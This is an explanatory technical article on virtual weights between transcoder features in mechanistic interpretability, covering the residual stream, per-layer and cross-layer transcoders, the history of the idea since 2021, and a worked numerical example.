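# Virtual weights between transcoder features: multiplying decoder vectors by encoder vectors

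## The residual stream, transcoders and what a feature reads and writes

A virtual weight measures how strongly one unit of a neural network acts on a later unit when no single trained weight joins the two. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a trained network's outputs from its internal computation, calculate virtual weights between the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to imitate the MLP layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Its hidden units are the features. Each is active on few inputs, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames or a particular sport. In the simplest case, the virtual weight between two features is the inner product of the vector that the earlier feature adds to the transformer's internal state and the vector used to compute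 the later feature's input from that state. Researchers can compute it from the trained weights without running the model.

### The residual stream as a running sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. A stack of blocks then adds to the vector at each token position. Each block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, and adds a linear function of that average to the vector at the current position. The MLP works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (the neurons), and multiplies by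 a second matrix to get back to the original size.

Write $x_{\text{pre}}^{l}$ for the vector at one position as it enters block $l$, and $x_{\text{mid}}^{l}$ for the same vector between the block's attention layer and its MLP. Then

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x_{\text{pre}}^{l} + \text{Attn}^{l}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l}),$$

where $\text{Attn}^{l}$ is the summed output of all the heads of layer $l$ at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector that collects these additions as the residual stream. Because every layer only adds, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Just before the MLP of layer $l$ it is

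$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x_{\text{pre}}^{1} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \text{Attn}^{k} + \sum_{k=1}^{l-1} \text{MLP}^{k}.$$

The two sums stop at different layers because the attention layer of block $l$ has run at this point but its MLP has not.

A layer reads from the residual stream by taking inner products with fixed vectors, and writes to it by adding a vector. The inner product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate inner products, so a later layer receives a separate contribution from each earlier addition, if we ignore the normalisation step that most models apply before each read. An added vector stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and these neurons may remove vectors in this way.

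### Why researchers replace the neurons

It is hard to describe what passes between two MLP layers in terms of neurons and their connections, because many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost orthogonal directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained one to compress five input features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it stored additional ones, but this caused interference, since one active feature then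 looks like slight activity in others. Sparsity keeps the interference low because sparse features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU can remove small errors.

Researchers began disputing this account of neurons in large models again in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects it and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, a pole being one sign of a neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted the neurons that a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions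 almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, which leaves more neurons to interpret but doesn't make any single neuron unreadable. For virtual weights, crowding in the residual stream matters most, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects this kind of compression there.

### Per-layer transcoders

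Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained wide, sparsely active substitutes for individual MLP layers. Such a per-layer transcoder takes the input $x$ of one MLP and predicts that MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The number of features, which is the length of $z$, is usually far greater than the number of dimensions of the residual stream.

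Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$. The feature's pre-activation is the inner product of this vector with $x$, plus entry $i$ of the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$. The ReLU sets a negative pre-activation to zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, which gives the activation $z_i$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder vector, and the transcoder adds $z_i$ times this vector to its output. An inactive feature adds nothing, so the output at any one token is a constant plus a sum of comparatively few scaled decoder vectors. The encoder and decoder vectors both have as many entries as the residual stream, but the equations do not require them to be similar, so a feature can read one direction and write a very different one.

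As an example of what an encoder vector can hold, Dunefsky and colleagues took a feature from the transcoder for the first MLP of GPT2-small, an early OpenAI language model, and computed the inner product of its encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all from European surnames and most of them Polish.

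Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\|_1.$$

The squared error keeps the transcoder's output close to the real MLP's. The other term is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the activations, which drives most of them to zero. The researcher chooses how much accuracy to give up for sparsity by setting $\lambda_1$.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the older tool for finding features, has the same shape as a transcoder but learns to reproduce its own input. If one SAE is trained before an MLP and another after it, any effect of a feature in the first on a feature in the second passes through all the MLP's neurons. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so the effect changes from input to input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, including its nonlinearity, which makes it possible to put a fixed weight between features on either side. Transcoder features also seem about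 as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. The sample was small and came from one layer of one model, Pythia-410M, so it doesn't show that transcoder features are more interpretable.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Similar features often emerge at several layers of a model. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept then appears many times over, and Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, give this duplication as a main reason why maps of feature interactions grow too large to analyse. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, lets one feature do the work of the duplicates. It still reads at a single layer, but it helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later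 ones:

$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l}), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\,a^{l'}.$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the residual stream where the MLP of layer $l$ reads it, $a^{l}$ contains the feature activations of layer $l$, and $\hat{y}^{l}$ is the CLT's reconstruction of the true MLP output $y^{l}$. JumpReLU returns a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. Each feature has its own threshold, learned during training.

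A feature of layer 3 has one encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}^{3}$, and a separate decoder vector for the output of each MLP from layer 3 to the last layer. A single activation scales all of these decoder vectors. In a model of 36 layers, a feature of layer 1 has 36 decoder vectors and a feature of layer 36 has one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a model with $L$ layers needs about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as it would with per-layer transcoders that have the same number of features.

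Since a feature contributes to many reconstructions, training has to fit all layers together. The loss that Ameisen and colleagues minimise is

$$\sum_{l}\|\hat{y}^{l} - y^{l}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\|\,a_i^{l}\big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ of layer $l$, joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researcher chooses. The function tanh levels off at 1. Once a feature is clearly active, further activation costs next to nothing, and the penalty comes close to a count of the active features. The norm of the decoder vectors is there to block a cheap escape, in which training shrinks every activation and lengthens the decoder vectors to match.

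Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with on the order of a hundred features active at each token position. CLTs have also been trained on vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words, by Chen, Li and Peng (2026) in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*.

The design also doesn't depend on JumpReLU. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pool the features of all layers, rank them at each token by activation times decoder norm, and keep a fixed number of the highest, which makes a sparsity penalty unnecessary. On the language model Qwen3-8B-Base, their CLT left 27.07% of the variance of the MLP outputs unexplained with 360 active features per token, against 32.17% for a JumpReLU version with 452. (The JumpReLU version didn't use the tanh sparsity penalty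 of Ameisen and colleagues, so this is not quite a comparison with their recipe.) Encoder and decoder vectors have the same roles under either scheme. But in a pooled ranking, whether a feature is active depends on its competitors in every layer as well as on its own pre-activation, so a change in its pre-activation is a less certain guide to what the feature will do.

### The layer convention

To compute virtual weights, one has to know exactly where a feature reads and where it begins to write, because a mistake of one layer adds or drops a decoder vector. In the equations of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature of layer $l$ reads the residual stream just before MLP $l$, after attention layer $l$ has added its output, and writes first to the output of MLP $l$. Because all features of layer $l$ read before any of them writes, a feature cannot affect another feature of the same layer at the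 same position, and the earliest features it can affect are those of layer $l+1$.

Zhuo and colleagues follow the same convention, but the CLT equation that Draye and colleagues print sums over strictly earlier layers, so a feature of layer $l$ would write first to MLP $l+1$. Taken literally, this leaves only a bias to reconstruct the first MLP. For weights from that library, the shapes and indices of the decoder matrices are a more reliable guide than the formula. Layer numbers can also be misleading. The 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues has no MLP in its layer 0, and its CLT has 17 layers.

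Dunefsky and colleagues and Draye and colleagues include biases, while Ameisen and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues do not. A bias shifts a pre-activation by a constant and does not affect how much one feature's activation changes another's pre-activation, so it is not part of a virtual weight.

The order within the block also has an exception. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the Pythia models run attention and MLP in parallel, so MLP $l$ reads $x_{\text{pre}}^{l}$ instead of $x_{\text{mid}}^{l}$. A feature of layer $l$ then reads the residual stream before attention layer $l$ has added anything, but it still receives the MLP outputs of layers 1 to $l-1$.

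### From one feature to another

Ameisen and colleagues found a feature in their 18-layer model that they label "Ultimate frisbee" and another that they label "Say a game name", which promotes the names of games as the next token. Suppose that the frisbee feature is in the earlier layer and is active on some token. How much does it affect the game-name feature at that position, and can we work this out from the weights alone?

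The virtual weight $V_{st}$ from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the inner product of $t$'s encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors $s$ uses to write to the residual stream before $t$ reads from it. For per-layer transcoders, that sum has only one term. If $V_{st}$ were 0.5 and the frisbee feature had an activation of 4, it would add 2 to the game-name feature's pre-activation through the residual stream, ignoring normalisation. The activation depends on the prompt, but the virtual weight is input-invariant because it is fixed by training. Whether the added 2 is enough to push the game-name feature over its threshold depends on everything else in the stream, including what attention heads bring in from other positions, which they weight differently on every prompt.

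## From weights between layers to weights between features

Elhage and colleagues defined virtual weights between whole layers in December 2021, more than two years before the first published work on transcoder circuits. Later researchers kept the multiplication but replaced the layers with other units, such as the features in the frisbee calculation.

### The definition of 2021

Every layer of a transformer reads the residual stream through an input matrix $W_I$ and writes to it through an output matrix $W_O$. Let $a^{1}$ be the activations of an earlier layer and $h^{2}$ the numbers that a later layer computes from the stream $x$ before it applies any nonlinearity. Then

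$$h^{2} = W_I^{2}\,x = W_I^{2}W_O^{1}\,a^{1} + W_I^{2}\,(x - W_O^{1}a^{1}).$$

The first term is what the later layer receives from the earlier one, and the second is what it receives from the rest of the stream. (The superscripts are layer numbers, not powers.) The product $W_I^{2}W_O^{1}$ therefore acts as a weight matrix, although it is not one of the model's trained parameters. Elhage and colleagues describe its entries as virtual weights "directly connecting any pair of layers", including layers that are far apart.

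The coordinates of the stream are arbitrary, which is one reason to study the product instead of the stream itself. If we rotate the stream and every matrix that reads or writes it, the model still computes the same function. Suppose that in a two-dimensional stream an earlier unit writes $(1, 2)$ and a later unit reads along $(3, -1)$. Their virtual weight is the inner product, $3 - 2 = 1$. A quarter turn changes the vectors to $(-2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. Every coordinate changes, but the inner product is still 1.

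The simplest virtual weights connect tokens to tokens. A transformer ends with an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final stream into a score for each possible next token. Its product with the embedding matrix, $W_U W_E$, has one entry for each pair of tokens, which gives the current token's effect on the next token's score through the stream alone. Elhage and colleagues say that this term often represents pairs that general grammar does not explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

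In 2021, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same expansion of a self-attention network into paths, and saw their own contribution as using such expansions for reverse engineering.

### MLPs, normalisation and attention heads

The models in the 2021 paper have at most two layers and no MLPs, so it covers MLPs in an appendix. There Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear expansion can't pass through an MLP because of GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU used in many language models. The expansion can still run up to the neurons' pre-activations or start again at their activations, so the appendix lists the step from one MLP's activations to a later MLP's pre-activations as a case where virtual weights arise. That step has one fixed matrix for the direct path along the residual stream, and one for each attention head, scaled by that head's attention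 pattern.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned bias. All of these steps except the division are the same for every input, so one can fold those steps into the neighbouring weights. The division rescales everything a layer reads at one position by the same factor. This preserves the relative sizes of the contributions to that read, but Elhage and colleagues warn that it makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

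Elhage and colleagues looked most closely at attention heads. A head has separate input matrices for its queries, keys and values, so it can read what an earlier head wrote in three ways. The earlier head can influence where the later head attends, through the later head's queries and keys, and what information it moves, through its values. Elhage and colleagues measured each connection in a two-layer model by the Frobenius norm of the matrix product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They divided this by the norms of the two factors and subtracted the amount expected from random matrices. The strongest connections ran from a head that attends mainly to the previous token to the keys of several "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it.

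They later corrected the figure because their software had reordered the factors of each product to save time. Reordering doesn't change the trace or the nonzero eigenvalues, but it does change the Frobenius norm. The corrected figure still shows the main connection, along with several others that were missing from the first version.

### Putting features in place of neurons

For two MLPs, the entry of $W_I^{2}W_O^{1}$ in row $j$ and column $i$ is the virtual weight from neuron $i$ of the earlier MLP to neuron $j$ of the later one. We can compute this weight for any transformer, but whether a person can interpret it depends on the neurons. If neuron $i$ responds to three unrelated things, the same number describes its influence in all three cases.

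A per-layer transcoder is itself a wide, sparse MLP whose encoder and decoder matrices take the places of $W_I$ and $W_O$, so $W_{\text{enc}}^{2}W_{\text{dec}}^{1}$ contains the virtual weights between the features of two transcoders. The transcoder also has a ReLU, but Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that this nonlinearity is acceptable, unlike the MLP's, because sparsity gives the transcoder hidden units that people can interpret. An analyst can stop at such a unit, describe what it represents and start again on the other side of its ReLU, whereas polysemantic neurons provide no good place to stop.

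Features differ from neurons by degree, and for some features the difference may be small. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are essentially single neurons. When the encoder and decoder vectors of two features both line up with those of single neurons, the virtual weight between the features is close to a rescaled weight between the neurons, so the transcoder adds little to that connection. The comparison requires some care because the cross-layer transcoders in that paper read the stream before layer normalisation, while the MLP's neurons respond to directions in the normalised vector.

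The substitution also makes the matrices very large. One of those transcoders, for the language model Llama 3.2 1B, has 32,768 features in each layer, which gives more than a billion virtual weights for a single pair of layers. All of them pass through a stream of 2,048 dimensions, so the matrix has rank at most 2,048 and its entries are far from independent. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping products of this kind in factored form, which here means storing the encoder and decoder matrices and multiplying out only the rows or columns one wants to inspect.

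### Why sparse autoencoders don't give a fixed weight across an MLP

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supplied interpretable features before transcoders came into use, but the same product applied to SAE features doesn't measure how one feature affects another through an MLP. Suppose one SAE reconstructs the MLP's input and another reconstructs its output. Let $d_i$ be the decoder vector of feature $i$ in the first and $e_j$ the encoder vector of feature $j$ in the second. The inner product $e_j \cdot d_i$ is defined, since both vectors have as many entries as the residual stream. But it leaves out the MLP's neurons, which lie between the input that $d_i$ is part of and the output that the second SAE reads.

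Dunefsky and colleagues consider what happens if one attributes the effect by multiplying the source feature's activation by a gradient. For an MLP with activation function $\phi$ the result is

$$a_i(x)\;\sum_{n} \phi'\big(h_n(x)\big)\,\big(e_j \cdot w_n^{\text{out}}\big)\big(w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, the sum runs over all the MLP's neurons, $h_n(x)$ is the pre-activation of neuron $n$, and $w_n^{\text{in}}$ and $w_n^{\text{out}}$ are the vectors it reads and writes. The two inner products in each term are fixed: the right-hand one takes the source feature to the neuron and the left-hand one takes the neuron to the target. The slope $\phi'$ between them is not fixed. For a ReLU it is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, and that depends on the whole input $x$, including parts that have nothing to do with feature $i$.

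Even with only two neurons, feature $i$ can excite feature $j$ on one prompt and inhibit it on another. Suppose the fixed parts of the neurons' terms are $3$ and $-2$. The effective weight from $i$ to $j$ is then 1 when both neurons are active, 3 when only the first is, $-2$ when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, and with GELU each slope varies continuously.

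In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a Polish surname feature before the MLP has a large attribution to a feature after the MLP on one sentence. The MLP may treat Polish surnames this way in general, or the other words in that sentence may happen to have activated the right neurons. The attribution is the same in both cases. Keeping every neuron in the circuit as a separate step would preserve the fixed weights but make the circuit too large to study.

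Averaging the attribution over many inputs produces a single number, but that number doesn't work as a weight. If the four cases above are equally common, the average effective weight is 0.5, which is wrong in all four. Text with a different mix of cases would give a different average. A virtual weight between transcoder features is the same on every input, so it needs no averaging.

The argument applies only to pairs of SAE features with an MLP between them. SAE features connected only by linear maps also have fixed products, and researchers were computing some of these in early 2024.

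### Products of dictionary features in early 2024

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. "Dictionary learning" is the general name for methods such as SAEs. They trained separate dictionaries on the embeddings, each attention layer's output and each MLP's output. The residual stream is the sum of these, so it can be written as a sum of dictionary features, each with a known decoder vector. To connect an earlier feature to a feature of an attention layer's output, they multiplied the earlier feature's decoder vector by a head's fixed matrices and then by the later feature's encoder vector. The head's attention pattern and the earlier feature's activation scale the result on each input.

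For features of an MLP's output, He and colleagues handled the nonlinearity with a method they call Approximate Direct Contribution. It applies to activation functions of the form $\phi(u) = u\,g(u)$, which include ReLU and GELU. The method holds the gate $g$ constant at its value on the current input and lets only the factor $u$ vary. For ReLU this gives the same answer as the gradient. For GELU the two differ, and the gate method has the advantage that, biases aside, its contributions add up to the target's pre-activation if the dictionaries reconstruct the stream perfectly. But the gate changes with the input, so the method gives a separate decomposition for each board position rather than a fixed weight between features on either side of an MLP.

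Such a decomposition can still be informative. In one position, three attention features together activated a feature for "the piece on c-3 is mine". One was for the player's own piece on d-2, one for the opponent's piece on c-2, and one for a current move at b-4. These are the conditions for flipping the piece between them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (March 2024) summarises this result but cautions that the dictionaries averaged roughly 60 to 100 active features in a stream of only 128 dimensions, and that in Anthropic's experience the weaker activations of such dense dictionaries tend to be polysemantic.

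The same issue also describes Anthropic's own calculation of weights between an SAE feature and words in the vocabulary. Batson, Chen and Jones gave an 18-layer model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and used activation times gradient to find the feature on "Jordan" that most favoured "basketball" over "golf". For each later attention head, they multiplied this feature's decoder vector by the head's matrices and then by the unembedding, with a normalisation step in between. Many heads mapped the basketball feature to words such as "NBA". The same heads mapped baseball and tennis features to words about those sports, so a search that began with single examples had found heads with a more general function. These paths from feature to word do not pass through any MLP.

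Two months earlier, in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Templeton and colleagues had proposed a way to deal with the MLP by training a sparse model to predict later activations from earlier ones. In one version, the model reads the stream before an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, which makes it a per-layer transcoder, though they didn't use that name. They could not yet say whether its features were better or worse than those of an SAE. For circuits, they saw its main benefit as allowing its input weights to compose directly with the outputs of earlier layers, and its output weights with the inputs of later ones. They presented this as an extension of the 2021 linear analysis to circuits that include MLP features. Their short note on preliminary experiments already contains the idea of the feature weight, but no worked example.

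### Transcoder circuits in GPT-2 Small

In spring 2024, two groups turned the observation about composing weights into a procedure. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) presented a method for circuit analysis with transcoders, which they called an occasionally discussed variant of SAEs, in a forum post of 30 April, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*. Their full paper followed in June. Ge and colleagues published their paper in May and presented transcoders as their own method, though neither group was the first to propose such a network.

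Ge and colleagues inserted transcoders for the MLPs of GPT-2 Small and SAEs for its embeddings and attention outputs. They write the effect of an upstream feature $i$, from dictionary $S$, on a feature $j$ of transcoder $T$ as

$$f_j^{T} = f_i^{S}\,\big(W_E^{T}W_D^{S}\big)_{ji}.$$

In this formula, the superscript $T$ is the transcoder's name, not a transpose, and $W_E$ is an encoder matrix, not the embedding. The right-hand side is only one contribution to the pre-activation of feature $j$, which is the sum of such terms over all upstream features, plus bias and error terms. The factor in brackets is the virtual weight. It is the same for every input, which they call "edge invariance". If a feature's main contributor becomes active again on another input, they expect the feature to respond again, unless new features with negative edges have also become active.

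With attention patterns held fixed, the active features form a graph in which every edge is linear. Longer paths are not linear in general, because each feature along the way has its own ReLU. Ge and colleagues find the part of the graph that matters for an output using a method they call Hierarchical Attribution. They run one backward pass from the output and stop the gradient at any feature whose attribution falls below a threshold, so that influence through discarded features doesn't count towards earlier ones. On 20 prompts of the type "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", the resulting subgraphs recovered more of the model's output score than subgraphs of the same size pruned after the backward pass.

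One of their smaller circuits involves a target feature that is active inside square brackets. In the sequence "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a first-MLP feature for the opening bracket accounted for 104.1% of the target's activation at the token "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". Shares above 100% are possible because other contributions are negative. At "3", which comes just after a closing bracket, the feature for that closing bracket suppresses the target. On average, 83.8% of the opening bracket's contribution passed through a single attention head.

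This circuit also shows a limit to edge invariance. The vectors and matrices on the route through that head are fixed, but the contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends to the bracket. Ge and colleagues found that the head's attention to an opening bracket weakens as the sentence continues. The virtual weight is the whole fixed relation between two features only when the edge stays at one token position.

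### The extension to cross-layer transcoders

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues extended virtual weights to cross-layer transcoders by replacing the single decoder vector with a sum of decoder vectors. They credit earlier work with deriving virtual weights for attention heads, SAE features and transcoder features, and they regard the two transcoder papers of 2024 as the closest to their own work.

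Later work has used the feature product outside language models. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to single-cell models, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies it to vision transformers. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses it to analyse features from their weights alone.

The term "virtual weight" has become more ambiguous as its use has spread. Ameisen and colleagues also use it for the derivative of a target's pre-activation with respect to a source's activation on one prompt, with attention patterns and normalisation factors frozen. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the term only in this second sense. In that paper, the weight is the product of the source's decoder vector, a matrix that describes how changes travel through the frozen model, and the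 target's encoder vector. The matrix includes the routes through attention, so the weight changes from prompt to prompt. A published "virtual weight" is input-invariant only if its formula has no such matrix between the decoder and the encoder.

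## Computing the weight between two per-layer transcoder features

The weight between two per-layer transcoder features is the inner product of the source's decoder vector $d_s$ and the target's encoder vector $e_t$. This product appears when we write out the target's pre-activation term by term.

### Deriving the product

Let the source $s$ belong to the transcoder of layer $m$ and the target $t$ to the transcoder of a later layer $l$, both at the same token position. The target's pre-activation is

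$$h_t = e_t \cdot x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is its encoder bias. Leaving normalisation aside, we can substitute the sum given earlier for the residual stream:

$$h_t = b_t + e_t \cdot x_{\text{pre}}^{1} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} e_t \cdot \text{Attn}^{k} + \sum_{k=1}^{l-1} e_t \cdot \text{MLP}^{k}.$$

The source's layer contributes the term with $k = m$ in the last sum. In their derivation, Dunefsky and colleagues now swap this MLP for its transcoder, on the condition that the transcoder approximates it well enough:

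$$e_t \cdot \text{MLP}^{m} \approx e_t \cdot b_{\text{dec}}^{m} + \sum_{j} a_j\,(d_j \cdot e_t).$$

Here $j$ runs over all features of layer $m$, and $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. The source's own term is

$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t) = a_s V_{st}.$$

The outputs of layers between $m$ and $l$ may depend on what the source feature writes to the residual stream. Those outputs are counted in the terms for their own layers, so $a_s V_{st}$ covers only the direct path along the residual stream.

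Dunefsky and colleagues call $a_s$ the input-dependent factor and $d_s \cdot e_t$ the input-invariant factor. Retraining either transcoder would produce different features and so a different input-invariant factor.

The full expression also includes two bias terms, the target's own $b_t$ and $e_t \cdot b_{\text{dec}}^{m}$, which the source's transcoder adds at every token regardless of which features are active. Neither belongs in $V_{st}$, but both are needed for the separate terms to add up to $h_t$. Dunefsky and colleagues keep bias vectors in their circuit graphs as leaf nodes, which have no inputs. Elhage and colleagues suggest adding a dimension to the stream that always equals one, and folding the biases into the weights that read from it or write to it. This doesn't change the virtual weight either, because the encoder vector gains an entry $b_t$ for the constant dimension but an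 ordinary feature's decoder vector has a zero there.

### A worked example

Take a residual stream with three dimensions, and let $d_s = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $e_t = (0.5, 1, 2)$. Then

$$V_{st} = 2 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.0.$$

If the source has an activation of 3 on some token, it adds 3.0 to the target's pre-activation there.

Whether the target is active also depends on the sum of the other terms in $h_t$, including biases. The table shows the target's activation with and without the source for four example values of this sum, first for a ReLU and then for a JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.5.

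| Sum of all other terms | Pre-activation without → with the source | Change in ReLU activation | Change in JumpReLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 → −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 → 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 → 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 → 7 | 3 | 3 |

The source raises the target's pre-activation by 3 in every row, but the activation can rise by less or, with a JumpReLU, by more. In the third row, the other terms bring the pre-activation to 2, just below the threshold. Adding the source's 3 brings it to 5, which is above the threshold, so the activation rises from 0 to 5.

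Published formulas differ in how they treat the target's activation function. Dunefsky and colleagues assume that the target is active so that they can ignore the ReLU, and they describe $a_s V_{st}$ as a contribution to the target's activation. Ameisen and colleagues note that, strictly, only the pre-activation is linear in the activations of earlier features. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* defines an edge as the source's activation times the derivative of the target's activation. On the direct path, this equals $a_s V_{st}$ when the target is active and zero when it isn't. The transcoders in that paper keep only the 1,024 highest-ranking features active on each input, so a positive pre-activation is not enough to make a target active.

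The linearity of the pre-activation also limits what a feature can detect in one step. Ameisen and colleagues give addition as an example. Suppose a feature receives one contribution that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, and is active on 1+4 and 2+3. Its pre-activations on these two problems add up to the same total as those on 1+3 and 2+4, because the same four contributions occur in both pairs. So it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in general directly from the two numbers, whatever its virtual weights, so the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations of digits.

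### Rescaling a feature without changing the transcoder

The value 1.0 in the example depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. We can halve the source's encoder vector, its bias and (for a JumpReLU) its threshold, and double its decoder vector, without changing the function the transcoder computes. The source's activation is then half as large on every input, but it multiplies a vector twice as long. In the example, $d_s$ becomes $(4, -2, 1)$ and $V_{st}$ becomes 2.0, while $a_s$ drops to 1.5, so the contribution stays at 3.0.

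Any positive factor works in place of 2. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes the same freedom for sparse autoencoders and allows any scalar, but with a ReLU the factor has to be positive and the bias has to change along with the encoder vector. Rescaling can change the output of transcoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations, because halving one feature's activation can push it out of the selection. Zhuo and colleagues avoid this by ranking features by activation times decoder norm, which rescaling doesn't change.

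The training method determines whether the scale is meaningful. A penalty on the activations alone, like that of Dunefsky and colleagues, can be reduced by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors, as described earlier. *Aligned Training* lists two remedies. One is to reset every decoder vector to length one after each training step, which fixes the scale. The other is to multiply each activation in the penalty by the norm of its decoder vector, as the tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues does. This removes the incentive to shrink activations, but the loss is then the same at every scale, so the final lengths depend on where training started and how it proceeded.

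Two source features can therefore affect a target equally and still have very different raw weights to it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends recording decoder norms for the related reason that setting a feature's activation to 1 in two different dictionaries is not necessarily an equal intervention.

### Choosing a scale

The simplest way to make sources comparable is to rescale all their decoder vectors to length one, which can be done after training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, describes a method that divides each decoder vector by its norm and multiplies the encoder weights and bias by that norm, so that the output doesn't change. A JumpReLU threshold must be multiplied by the norm too. In the example, the norm of $d_s$ is $\sqrt{5.25} \approx 2.29$, so the weight becomes 0.44, the activation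 becomes 6.87 and the contribution is still 3.0. A weight on this scale measures how much the target's pre-activation rises for each unit of length that the source writes. It needs no data and remains input-invariant.

The alternative is to multiply the weight by the source's typical activation, for instance its mean over the tokens on which it is active. If that mean is 2, the scaled weight in the example is 2.0. After the halving and doubling above, the mean is 1 and the raw weight is 2.0, so the scaled weight is still 2.0. The scaled weight estimates how much the source adds to the target on an ordinary token where the source is active. Because the mean comes from a particular collection of text, the scaled weight depends on that text as well as on the trained weights. Ameisen and colleagues also account for how often the two features are active together. Their "expected residual attribution"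 multiplies $V_{st}$ by the source's average activation over the data, counting the activation as zero on every token where the target is inactive.

The two scales can rank sources differently. With unit decoders, the source in the example has a weight of 0.44 and a typical activation of about 4.6, so it usually adds 2.0. A second source with a unit-decoder weight of 0.8 and a typical activation of 1 would rank higher on the unit-decoder scale, though it usually adds only 0.8. Scaling by typical activations is therefore better for finding what normally drives a target, while unit decoders are suitable when only the weights are available.

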